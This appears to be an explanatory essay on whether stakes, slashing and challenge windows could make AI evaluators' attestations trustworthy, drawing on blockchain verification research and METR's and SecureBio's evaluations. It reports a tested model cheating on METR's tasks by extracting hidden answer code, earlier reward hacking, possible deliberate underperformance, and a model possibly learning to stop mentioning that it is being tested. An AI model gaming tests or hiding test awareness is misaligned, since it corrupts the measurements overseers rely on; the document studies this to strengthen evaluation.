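# Staking, slashing and challenge windows for AI evaluators

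## What AI evaluators attest to, and how an attestation can be false

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and reports the result. Some evaluators measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour that the developer (the company whose system they test) did not intend, or examine the developer's safety procedures. At the end, the evaluator issues an attestation, a signed statement that it ran a named evaluation on a named system and obtained a stated result.

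Most readers of an attestation cannot repeat the test, so they depend on the evaluator's honesty and competence. Under a family of proposals borrowed from blockchain research, the evaluator would lock up a sum of money, called a stake, and lose some or all of it if somebody successfully disputed the attestation. Whether this could work depends first on what evaluators claim and how those claims can be false.

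### One evaluation, from contract to result

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that this team would check for confidential material and would not interfere with its conclusions, and METR reports that it changed none of them. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

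OpenAI ordinarily restricts what outside assessors can disclose. The contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the result.

METR tested the model through an API, which let it send requests to the model running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" variant that lacks the usual refusals. It also supplied the model's raw intermediate reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then ran its suite of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The results give a "50% time horizon", which is the length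 of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

The measurement was unreliable because the model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Scoring the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR published all three figures but said none was robust. It still judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

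People outside both organisations use these numbers. Transformer calls METR's time-horizon graph "Exhibit A" for exponential growth in AI capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a way to verify developers' promises.

METR's post contains three kinds of claims. The claim that METR ran this suite on this version of the model is a matter of record. The 11.3 hours is a calculation that is true only under the rule used for scoring cheating. The claim that the model falls short of "Critical" is expert opinion. Strictly speaking, an attestation covers the first two, and a stake suits them much better than it suits the opinion.

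How much anyone can check also depends on how much the evaluator wrote down. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to specify the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the validity checks and the harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. These details can change results considerably. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A score reported without its budget is therefore hard to prove false, since a wide range of later results would be compatible with it.

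### How a result can be wrong

In the crudest kind of false attestation, an evaluator reports a result from a run that never took place. The fabrication should be provable, because a real run through an API leaves requests on the developer's servers, transcripts on the evaluator's and a bill for computing. But the evidence can be thin. OpenAI, for example, offers some assessors "zero-data retention", which could leave the evaluator with the only full transcripts.

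A genuine run on the wrong system is harder to detect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, had access to several checkpoints (saved versions) of the same OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The wording is careful because an evaluator using an API has little means of telling which version is answering. If a developer swapped versions, the evaluator would sign a false attestation in good faith, and the developer would have no stake to lose for lying.

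Testing a different variant of a model can reverse a finding. One of SecureBio's tasks asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. The railfree variant set a new high score, but the launch candidate refused the task outright. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They think the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically feasible.

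Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. Someone who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different system, and may seem to refute a result that was correct when first reported.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is accurate. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine two models of equal ability, each of which solves half of a set of tasks. A tester who keeps only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails can accurately report scores of 100% and 0%. Doing this deliberately is deceit by omission. It usually leaves evidence only if the evaluator committed beforehand to what it would run and report, so Wohnig and colleagues propose that testers register a cryptographic fingerprint of each test and its scoring rule in advance.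 An evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish may also have to leave a finding out.

A careless evaluator can attest to something false without lying, and the error often leaves plenty of evidence. When METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the first pass gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, where a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the task, and the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. An evaluator who skipped that review would have sincerely published a figure about twice as high as the corrected one, and anyone with the transcripts could have shown the mistake.

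The transcripts would not show how much care the evaluator owed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its scope and disclosed the shortfall. If it had missed something important, the blame would have been hard to divide between SecureBio and the company that set the schedule.

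Careful evaluators make honest errors too, because tests contain faults. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to count as a standard risk, and lists ones with incorrect reference answers, missing files, or scoring that demands unstated details. Answers may also have leaked into a model's training data, or the model may recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Evidence of these errors can surface long after publication, sometimes because the evaluator went looking. SecureBio's published principles promise errata when it discovers mistakes or changes its mind. A rule that took money for every admitted mistake would give SecureBio a reason to stop issuing them.

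People dispute some results that nobody can show to be wrong. Two evaluators with identical transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol could honestly attest to 11.3 hours and 270 hours respectively, provided each stated the scoring rule. People also disagree about what the model's behaviour means, and the logs can't show which interpretation is right. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's rather open misbehaviour. Transformer countered with a finding by Apollo Research, another evaluator, that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor had, which might mean that it had learned to keep quiet about it.

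Logs and transcripts can show that a figure is wrong but seldom why, so proving an error doesn't prove that anyone lied. If an attestation gives 13 hours and a second count finds 6, fraud, a sloppy review and an honest oversight would explain the difference about equally well. A scheme that takes the stake for any wrong result will therefore punish honest people, but requiring proof of deceit will let many wrong results go unpunished.

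### Attest, wait, challenge, decide

Suppose an evaluator locks up a stake of $100,000 and signs an attestation that a specific suite, run on a specific checkpoint with a stated harness and budget and with cheating scored as failure, gave a horizon of 13 hours. Others then have a challenge window of 30 days to dispute the statement. Meanwhile, readers treat the result as correct unless someone overturns it in time. This is called optimistic acceptance, and it means nobody has to pay for a full check of every report. If nobody disputes the result within the 30 days, the evaluator collects its fee and recovers the stake.

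Suppose instead that a researcher reads the transcripts and concludes that many of the successes on long tasks came from shortcuts. She becomes a challenger by filing her evidence and posting a deposit of, say, $10,000, which is meant to make frivolous disputes expensive. An adjudicator then decides the case. For some faults, the adjudicator can be a computer program. For example, a program can check whether the published transcripts match the fingerprint the evaluator signed. But a person or a committee has to decide whether a shortcut counts as cheating.

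If the adjudicator upholds the challenge, the evaluator is slashed, meaning it forfeits part or all of its stake. The attestation no longer stands, and the challenger recovers her deposit and typically receives a share of the forfeited money. If the adjudicator rejects the challenge, the challenger loses her deposit and the evaluator keeps its stake. The adjudicator can be wrong. A finding of fault against an honest evaluator is a false flag. False flags are most likely with the careless, mistaken and merely disputed results described above.

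METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have fitted this protocol poorly. Under terms like those OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs stay confidential, so an outsider willing to post a deposit would have had no transcripts to file in the weeks before release, when the result matters most. Nearly any challenge to METR's statement would also have failed, because METR gave three figures, explained each and vouched for none. That was honest, but it left the reader without a reliable measurement. Because a stake penalises false statements, an evaluator with money at risk may state less.

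### Why the question became pressing, and who posts a stake

Two developments in 2026 made evaluators' statements more important. After AI agents under test attacked outside businesses and government websites, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

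OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Meanwhile, California's governor signed one act on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

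Embedding evaluators in an AI company lets them see more evidence but does little to help others check their work. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish much of the relevant evidence, so trusted outsiders should examine it and share what evidence and conclusions they can. Few potential challengers will ever read the documents behind the evaluator's public statement, so it is natural to ask what the evaluator would lose if that statement were false.

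Slashable stakes for AI evaluators are so far mostly proposals. Wohnig and colleagues propose one for PeerBench, a community-run testing platform whose reputation system is partly inspired by blockchain governance. Test authors and reviewers would put up collateral. PeerBench has a prototype online, but the paper describes staking as part of "an ideal workflow".

The published arrangements of frontier-model evaluators do not appear to use bonds. OpenAI's contract excerpts cover confidentiality and publication but contain no bond. SecureBio's principles rely on disclosure, control over its own analysis, and errata. METR's account of its GPT-5.6 Sol work mentions no deposit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Unpublished contracts could still include bonds.

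Evaluators already have their reputation and their next invitation at stake. The developer controls the invitation, so an evaluator can lose it by writing an accurate report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the new laws, says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

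## How large a stake must be to deter a false attestation

Evaluators already risk their reputation and access, and a stake adds money to what they can lose. A short calculation shows how large the stake must be. It assumes that the evaluator weighs only money. Most evaluators aren't like that, but the stake is meant to deter the ones who are.

### The deterrence condition

Let G be what the evaluator gains from a false attestation that survives, S the stake it loses if someone exposes the falsehood, and p the probability of exposure. With probability 1 − p the lie succeeds and brings in G. With probability p it fails and costs S. Lying therefore loses money on average when

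(1 − p)G − pS < 0

Solving for the probability gives p > G/(G + S), and solving for the stake gives S > G(1 − p)/p.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses this payoff for a platform that runs language models for customers and can repeat a disputed run. The caption of its payoff diagram, however, gives the threshold as G/S. The threshold is G/(G + S) if a liar who is caught forfeits the gain, and G/S if the liar keeps it, since the condition for deterrence is then G − pS < 0. The second rule requires a stake of G/p, which is larger than the first rule's stake by exactly G. The difference matters little when the stake is much larger than the gain. But when the two are equal, the first rule requires a 50% chance of exposure and the second requires certainty.

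Which rule suits an AI evaluator depends on the form of the gain. A client can withhold a fee until the challenge window closes, but nobody can take back a developer's goodwill or the money saved by skipping the tests. The figures below use the first, more lenient rule, so if anything they are too low.

Suppose a false report is worth $2 million to the evaluator and has a 10% chance of exposure. The stake must then exceed $2 million × 0.9/0.1, or $18 million. (If the evaluator keeps the gain, it must exceed $20 million.) The required stake rises in proportion to the gain, and it climbs steeply as exposure becomes rare:

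| Gain from lying | p = 50% | p = 25% | p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.2m | $0.6m | $1.8m | $3.8m | $19.8m |
| $2 million | $2m | $6m | $18m | $38m | $198m |
| $20 million | $20m | $60m | $180m | $380m | $1,980m |

Both inputs are hard to estimate. Exposure may be rare simply because nobody has a reason to check. As for the gain, Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, split it into two parts. They built a prototype network in which staked validators score machine-learning models against test data, which makes it a closer relative of AI evaluation than most blockchain designs. In their condition, the expected slash must cover the effort a validator saves by not doing the scoring, plus the most it could gain from a false score outside the protocol. (Their proof drops a term for the reward that an undetected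 liar still collects. The condition survives if a false report would earn no more than an honest one, because the honest validator collects that reward for certain.)

The saved effort is easy to estimate, but the gain from outside the system is harder. Li and Dahmani simply assume that this gain has an upper limit. According to *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022), blockchain attackers in many past cases gained more from outside the system than the rewards they gave up, and would have done so even if the attack had made the currency worthless.

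Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, take their rule for deterrence from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. People who weigh only costs and benefits will stay honest if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is larger than what they would gain by cheating. A larger penalty can therefore make up for less frequent checking. This saves money, because a penalty that nobody incurs costs very little, but it works only if the offender can pay.

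### What evaluators have to lose

METR finished 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, after revenue of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A stake of $18 million would have been more than three times those net assets. If METR had staked all of them, a 10% chance of exposure would have deterred only gains below about $600,000. To deter a gain of $2 million, the chance of exposure would have had to be above 27%. METR may well have grown since, but probably not enough to cover the stakes on the right-hand side of the table.

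Other organisations' funding gives a sense of scale. AVERI, a new institute that promotes AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *former openai policy chief launches institute for independent ai safety audits*. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more, at £66 million per financial year, and its parent ministry, DSIT, has planned £60 million a year for it from 2026/27 to 2029/30. But this is public money, so slashing it would mostly punish taxpayers.

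Economists who study liability call a party judgment-proof when its assets fall short of what it could owe. It has too little reason to be careful, because any loss beyond its assets falls on somebody else. Raising the nominal penalty doesn't change this. A stake has one advantage over a fine, because the evaluator hands over the money beforehand and can't spend or hide it. But requiring the money beforehand also prevents an evaluator that can't raise $18 million from signing the attestation.

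Evaluators that can raise the stake still lose the return it could earn elsewhere while it is locked up. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) puts this cost at 4.7% to 7.4% a year, based on returns from low-risk staking on Ethereum. At those rates, locking up $18 million costs about $70,000 to $110,000 for each 30-day challenge window. If the fee for the evaluation is $200,000, even an honest evaluator loses roughly 35% to 55% of it to this cost.

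*AgentCity* (2026), which proposes rules for economies of autonomous AI agents, has the same problem. On a $100,000 mission, an honest agent must lock up about $376,000 for each high-risk task. The agent gets the money back after hours or days, but the paper concludes that only participants with cheap or idle capital could rationally take part. Among AI evaluators, that would favour big consultancies over small nonprofits, regardless of how well they test.

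The calculation also assumes that the person who gains is the person who stakes. A false "safe" result mostly benefits the developer, who can release a product on schedule. If the developer has secretly swapped models, the evaluator has nothing to gain, and a stake won't change anyone's behaviour, however large it is. If the evaluator knows that the result is false, its G is whatever the developer passes on. A developer with much more at stake than the evaluator can afford a large bribe.

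Finally, the stake must still be locked when the evidence arrives. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) counts a validator as slashable only if proof of its violation turns up before it withdraws its stake. So p is the chance that a false attestation is exposed before the stake is released, which may be much lower than the chance that it is ever exposed. If half of the false attestations that are exposed come to light only after release, a 10% chance becomes 5%, and the required stake rises from $18 million to $38 million.

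Shang and colleagues propose releasing the stake gradually after a participant asks to leave, over 200 days in their example. If a researcher exposed a false attestation 150 days into that withdrawal, a quarter of the stake would be left. A longer schedule would keep some stake in place for later discoveries, but capital costs accumulate for as long as the stake is held.

### Withheld earnings instead of a deposit

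Lin and Zhang propose a market in which strangers rent out their graphics cards to run AI models. A worker in this market might secretly run a smaller, cheaper model than the customer paid for. To try to avoid tying up workers' capital, the system delays their pay instead of requiring a large deposit. Each payment is held for a confirmation window, and workers caught cheating on one job forfeit all their pending payments. Lin and Zhang call this "earnings as collateral".

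After a worker delivers a result, a random draw decides whether an auditor will repeat the job. A worker who earns r per job and completes λ jobs a day, with a window of W days, has rλW in pending pay at risk once the window has filled. A busier worker has more to lose, so auditors can check a smaller share of its jobs. If the window is seven days, auditors catch 90% of the cheating in the jobs they repeat, and the safety margin is two, then repeating about 0.32 jobs per worker per day is enough, whether the worker completes 200 jobs a day or 20,000. New workers have no pay pending, so auditors check them intensively at first. With that checking, a new worker needs to deposit only about a ninth of one payment.

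BeeNet, an early network of this kind, pays contributors in internal credits and holds their earnings for seven days. Lin and Zhang take this from the operator's documentation and could not verify how the network works internally.

Withheld fees are a much weaker deterrent for AI evaluators. Lin and Zhang can assume that a worker gains no more from cheating on a job than the payment for it, because cheating saves only computing costs. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if the worker can profit elsewhere, for instance by reselling customers' prompts. Suppose an evaluator completes ten evaluations a year at $200,000 each. With a 30-day challenge window, it has about $164,000 in fees pending on average, which is far too little to deter a lie worth $2 million. Withholding a full year of fees would raise the collateral to $2 million, but the chance of exposure would still have to exceed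 50% to deter the lie.

Some evaluators have no fees to withhold. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free tokens from them. Its risk assessments are unpaid, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Withholding access instead of money would give developers even more power over the people who test their systems.

### Why a larger stake cannot rescue a poor adjudicator

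So far only liars have lost their stakes. Adjudicators also make mistakes, and Lin and Zhang's most useful result concerns what those mistakes do to the whole scheme. The probability of exposure, p, combines two steps: somebody checks the report, and the adjudicator then reaches the right verdict. Let a be the chance that somebody checks a report, d the chance that the adjudicator finds fault with a checked report that is false, and f the chance that it finds fault with a checked report that is honest. Let r be the fee. Lin and Zhang assume that a caught cheat keeps the gain, so deterrence requires

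a × d × S ≥ G

An honest evaluator, meanwhile, loses a × f × S per report to false flags on average. Suppose it will put up with losing at most a share ε of its fee this way. Then it takes part only if

a × f × S ≤ ε × r

The first condition puts a floor under the rate of checking, at G/(dS). The second puts a ceiling on it, at εr/(fS). A workable rate exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling, which comes down to

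f/d ≤ εr/G

The stake has dropped out. Doubling it allows half as many checks, but each wrongful verdict then costs twice as much, so the honest evaluator is exactly where it was. (If a caught cheat forfeits the gain, the right-hand side grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ad), which is about 11% when p is 10%. A larger stake still doesn't help.)

In Lin and Zhang's example, cheating gains as much as the job pays, honest workers tolerate a 1% loss, and the auditor catches 90% of cheating. The auditor must then wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest work it checks. The scheme works easily at an error rate of 0.1%, but at 1% no rate of checking works. For an evaluator who earns a $200,000 fee and could gain $2 million by cheating, the limit is ten times stricter, so the adjudicator must wrongly condemn fewer than one in a thousand of the honest reports it examines.

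An error rate of one in a thousand might be achievable where the adjudicator repeats a deterministic computation and compares the outputs. Lin and Zhang repeated a few requests on BeeNet and got identical answers, though they note that the sample is far too small to estimate a false-flag rate. An adjudicator who must decide whether a model's shortcut counts as cheating will surely err more often than that.

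The model assumes that honest and false reports are equally likely to be checked, but in a challenge system they may not be. If challengers are good at spotting suspicious work, honest evaluators will face fewer checks, and the scheme can work with a worse adjudicator. If challengers target the results that are most controversial or most damaging to a developer, the bound gets tighter. Appeals and a right to abstain in unclear cases would also reduce false flags, as Lin and Zhang point out. But a dishonest evaluator who knows that unclear cases go unpunished will try to make its own case unclear, which also lowers d.

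An honest participant's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with every round. In the model of *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026), it collects its reward only if no audit ever falsely rejects it. If every report is checked and the false-flag rate is 1%, an evaluator has only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 honest reports without a wrongful finding. Lin and Zhang count only the forfeited money, though they concede that a falsely flagged participant also loses time and reputation. An evaluator's reputation may be worth more than its stake.

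### How much of the stake to take

In these formulas, S is the amount the evaluator loses, which may be less than its full stake. Slashing all of an $18 million stake deters a single lie as well as slashing a fifth of a $90 million stake, and a wrongful verdict costs an honest evaluator the same either way. The larger stake ties up five times as much capital. Partial slashing is gentler only when it takes less money, and then it also deters less.

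The fraction slashed matters more when an evaluator can cheat repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator with $90 million at stake loses a fifth of its remaining stake each time it is caught, while the gain from lying stays the same. The first penalty is $18 million, but the second is $14.4 million, which is below the threshold in the worked example.

Shang and colleagues analyse this weakness in three protocols for running AI models, including EigenAI. They find that all three pass the test for a single decision, but calculate from the published parameters that an operator who cheats constantly would earn between 1.5% and 8% more than an honest one. The weakness is likely to matter less for AI evaluators, because they sign far fewer statements, they sign them under their own names, and one proven fabrication would probably end their business.

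In simulations by Shang and colleagues, full slashing, which confiscates the whole stake, left every cheating strategy 84% to 87% worse off than honesty. It also took an honest operator's entire stake every time it was falsely flagged, which is why working systems take only a part. Lin and Zhang assume that participants are indifferent to risk, but a nonprofit that could lose all its reserves to one bad verdict would reasonably stay away even if the odds, and therefore the average loss, were small.

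Blockchain designers have tried milder penalties. *SoK* (2025), a survey of systems in which operators make promises about upcoming transactions, lists forfeiture of a fixed amount, a temporary freeze on the stake, and temporary exclusion with the resulting loss of income. A fixed amount has the advantage of not shrinking after each offence. Exclusion requires no financing, but it hurts an evaluator with paying clients more than one funded by donations.

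*Canonical LST* (2026) describes a graduated penalty on the Tezos blockchain, where validators who sign two conflicting statements lose little if the fault is isolated and more if many validators do so at once. The rule treats simultaneous faults as a sign of collusion. Among AI evaluators, simultaneous faults could just as easily come from a broken task in a benchmark they all use, and the heaviest penalties would then fall on honest evaluators.

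Shang and colleagues instead vary the penalty with the participant's record, from 20% of the stake to 50% as suspicion grows. In their baseline model audits never err, so one finding of fault raises suspicion to its maximum and no number of clean audits can lower it. An honest evaluator wrongly faulted once would therefore remain under maximum suspicion forever. Lenient treatment of newcomers also gives evaluators a reason to split into subsidiaries. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) therefore requires any slashing rule to impose the same total penalty whether or not a stake is split among several identities.

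A more promising approach for evaluators would be to vary the penalty with the kind of proof. In the earlier example of a $200,000 fee and a $2 million temptation, suppose somebody checks a quarter of all reports. If any wrong figure costs the evaluator its stake, the adjudicator might catch 90% of the false reports checked but also penalize 5% of the honest ones, since careful people make mistakes. A stake of $6.9 million would deter lying, but honest evaluators would lose an average of about $86,000 per report, or 43% of the fee, which few would accept.

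Suppose instead that the evaluator loses its stake only on proof that it invented a run, and otherwise just corrects the record. The adjudicator might then catch 40% of false reports and wrongly condemn one honest report in 5,000. The average loss to an honest evaluator falls to about $900 per report, but p is now only 10%, so the required stake is back at $18 million. These error rates are invented, but a stricter standard of proof does make honest evaluators safer while increasing the sum they must be able to lock up.

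## Challenge windows and the incentive to check

The stake needed to deter a lie depends heavily on p, the chance that somebody exposes a false attestation while the stake is still locked. In a challenge system, p depends on whether anyone finds checking worthwhile, and it is usually not worthwhile to check a report that is probably correct.

### From posting to payout

Optimistic acceptance is best known from optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results to it. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes the usual version, in which the window lasts seven days and the main blockchain acts as the adjudicator. A successful challenger receives half of the operator's stake, and the system burns (destroys) the other half.

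Other designs divide forfeited deposits differently. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation from the Ethereum blockchain. Truebit gives successful challengers at most half of the operator's deposit. Some of the deposit refunds the customer's taxes, and the rest goes into a fund that rewards future checks. A challenger who loses forfeits her deposit, half to the operator as compensation for defending itself and half to the fund. An earlier design, in *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016), splits a cheat's deposit among the parties the cheat harmed.

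Users can't withdraw their money from a rollup until its challenge window closes. Newton, a protocol whose operators attest to the outcome of automated policy checks, lets customers use an attestation immediately. Newton's *Slashing and Challenge Mechanism* gives a reference default of 100 blocks, or about 20 minutes, for the challenge window and a default penalty of 10% of the stake. This short window may be enough for Newton because a program can repeat the policy check and prove that the answer was wrong, although the customer may have acted on the attestation before the proof arrives.

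AI evaluators would face the same choice on a longer timescale. If a report couldn't be used until a 30-day window closed, the model's release would be postponed by a month. SecureBio recently had four business days for a whole evaluation. Without the delay, the developer could release the model based on a false report, and a successful challenge two weeks later would only punish the evaluator.

The stake has to stay locked until the challenge window closes. The code for Dria's registry of oracles (operators who supply language-model outputs to blockchain applications) did not enforce this. CodeHawks' *No Slashing Mechanism Allows Malicious Oracles to Exit Without Consequences*, a finding from an audit contest, reported that an oracle could submit false answers, unregister and withdraw its whole stake at once. The contest's judge accepted the finding, which had a severity rating of medium.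 The registry also had no slashing rule, so a delay alone would have achieved little. The finding recommended adding a slashing rule and a withdrawal delay of perhaps seven days, during which others could report misconduct.

### If nobody cheats, checking does not pay

Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, present open-source software for running AI models under optimistic acceptance. Their analysis of its incentives, which is theoretical, uses five quantities:

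- S is the stake that a cheat loses when caught.
- C is the cost of doing the computation, and also of checking it.
- B is the benefit of cheating without being caught (the G of the deterrence condition).
- R is the checker's reward for catching a cheat.
- L is the checker's own loss if a false result stands.

Suppose the operator is an AI evaluator with the $18 million stake and $2 million temptation from the earlier example. Suppose also that running or repeating the evaluation costs $90,000, that a successful challenger gets half the stake, and that the checker loses nothing if a false report stands. The example excludes the fee.

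| | Evaluator cheats | Evaluator is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker: R − C = $8.91m; evaluator: −S = −$18m | Checker: −C = −$90,000; evaluator: −C = −$90,000 |
| Checker does not check | Checker: −L = $0; evaluator: B = $2m | Checker: $0; evaluator: −C = −$90,000 |

The verifier's dilemma is a cycle in the incentives to check and to cheat. If evaluators never cheat, each check costs $90,000 and earns nothing, so checkers stop. Cheating then brings in $2 million, but it also makes checking very profitable, so checkers return and cheating stops paying.

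The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where each side acts at random with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. Let q be the probability that the evaluator cheats and v the probability that the checker checks. The checker is indifferent when

q(R − C) + (1 − q)(−C) = −qL, which gives q = C/(R + L)

and the evaluator is indifferent when

−vS + (1 − v)B = −C, which gives v = (B + C)/(B + S)

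The theorem in *opML* has R + S in the second denominator, but the proof gives B + S. With the numbers above, evaluators falsify 1% of reports and checkers examine about 10.5%, so roughly nine reports in a thousand are false and go unnoticed. If cheating fell to 0.5%, a check would earn $45,000 on average, half its cost, so nobody would check.

Doubling both the stake and the reward halves the rate of cheating to 0.5%, but also cuts the rate of checking to 5.5%. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) finds the same effect in a similar model. A larger reward makes checkers less active because it deters the cheats they would have caught.

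Recruiting more checkers doesn't help in their model either. In their example, a successful cheat could steal $1 billion and the operator has $1 million at stake. Going from one checker to 12 leaves the chance that at least one person checks at 99.9%, but raises the rate of false claims from 0.9 to 5.3 per million. This is because checkers who expect to share the reward find checking worthwhile only when fraud is more common.

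Real checkers have other motives, a point made by Landis and also by Mamageishvili and Felten. For example, some rollup users run checking software to protect their own transactions. L in the formula stands for this motive. An insurer that would lose $9 million on a false safety report would find checking worthwhile at a cheating rate of 1% even without a reward, although it would rather let another insurer pay for the check.

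*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no scheme of rewards and fines has an equilibrium in which the operator and the checkers are all honest with certainty. The proof assumes that a checker reports only "Success" or "Fail", that an honest result always passes the check, and that checking costs something. If the operator is certain to be honest, a checker knows that the right answer is "Success" and can report it without paying to check.

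The second assumption often fails in AI evaluation. Honest reports contain broken tasks and overlooked shortcuts, like those in METR's first pass on GPT-5.4, so a careful checker could expect to find mistakes even if nobody lied. This should weaken the dilemma considerably, provided that checkers are paid for finding honest mistakes. Under the rule that best protects honest evaluators, they lose their stake only for a proven fabrication, so someone else would have to fund a reward for ordinary errors.

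### Planted errors, random audits and paid checks

Teutsch and Reitwießner break the second assumption on purpose. In about one task in a thousand, Truebit forces the operator to present a wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. The operator first commits to fingerprints of both a correct and an incorrect answer. A random draw based on the operator's secret number and data from the next block then determines which answer it must present. Checkers must commit to a challenge before they learn the secret number. If somebody challenges a forced error, the operator reveals the number to prove the error was forced, and supplies the correct answer.

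The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. With one forced error per thousand tasks, it must be at least a thousand times the cost of a check, or $90 million for a $90,000 evaluation. Truebit's customers pay for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. Planting an error in every twentieth evaluation would reduce the minimum jackpot to $1.8 million, but one attestation in twenty would then be deliberately false. This could work only if the challenge window delays use of the evaluations, since readers would otherwise act on the planted errors.

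The jackpot rule must also discourage people from claiming the prize several times under different names. If k challengers report the same forced error, each gets the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1). Someone using two identities therefore collects half the jackpot with each, the same total as with one. In a later description of Truebit, *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), the total reward, rather than each share, shrinks by this factor, so adding a duplicate identity loses money.

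Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that an attacker could exploit the original rule by challenging a forced error a hundred times. That would wipe out the jackpot and drive honest checkers away, and the attacker could then post a false result. They propose that checkers choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that at least one examines any given result is above 99%.

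Landis suggests hiding "Easter eggs", rewards that a checker finds only by searching properly. For AI evaluation, this could mean planting errors in the evidence instead of the attestation, so that no false result would be published. A registry could add a few doctored transcripts to the files that checkers receive, pay whoever identifies them, and disclose them afterwards. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar planted flags to keep verifiers of AI training honest. Nobody appears to have tried this with evaluation transcripts.

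Random audits are simpler. If an auditor repeats a random share of results whatever the expected profit, cheats can't count on nobody checking. Landis derives the same threshold as the deterrence condition, and notes that random auditing saves little work when the gain is much larger than the stake. If the gain is 24 times the stake, audits must cover more than 96% of results. In the $18 million example, they need to cover only 10%. But an auditor on a fixed salary can also skip the work.

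Conway and colleagues therefore adopt an "attention challenge", which can identify idle checkers. The operator first publishes only a fingerprint of its result. Each checker combines the result with her own blockchain address, and must respond if the resulting number falls below a threshold. Only a checker who has computed the result can tell whether she has to respond. If she fails to respond when she should, she pays a fine, so checking pays whenever the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the fine, exceeds C. In their example, a check costs $0.001, the chance is 0.1% and the fine is $1. The expected fine then exactly equals the cost of the check, so the fine would have to be slightly higher for checking to pay.

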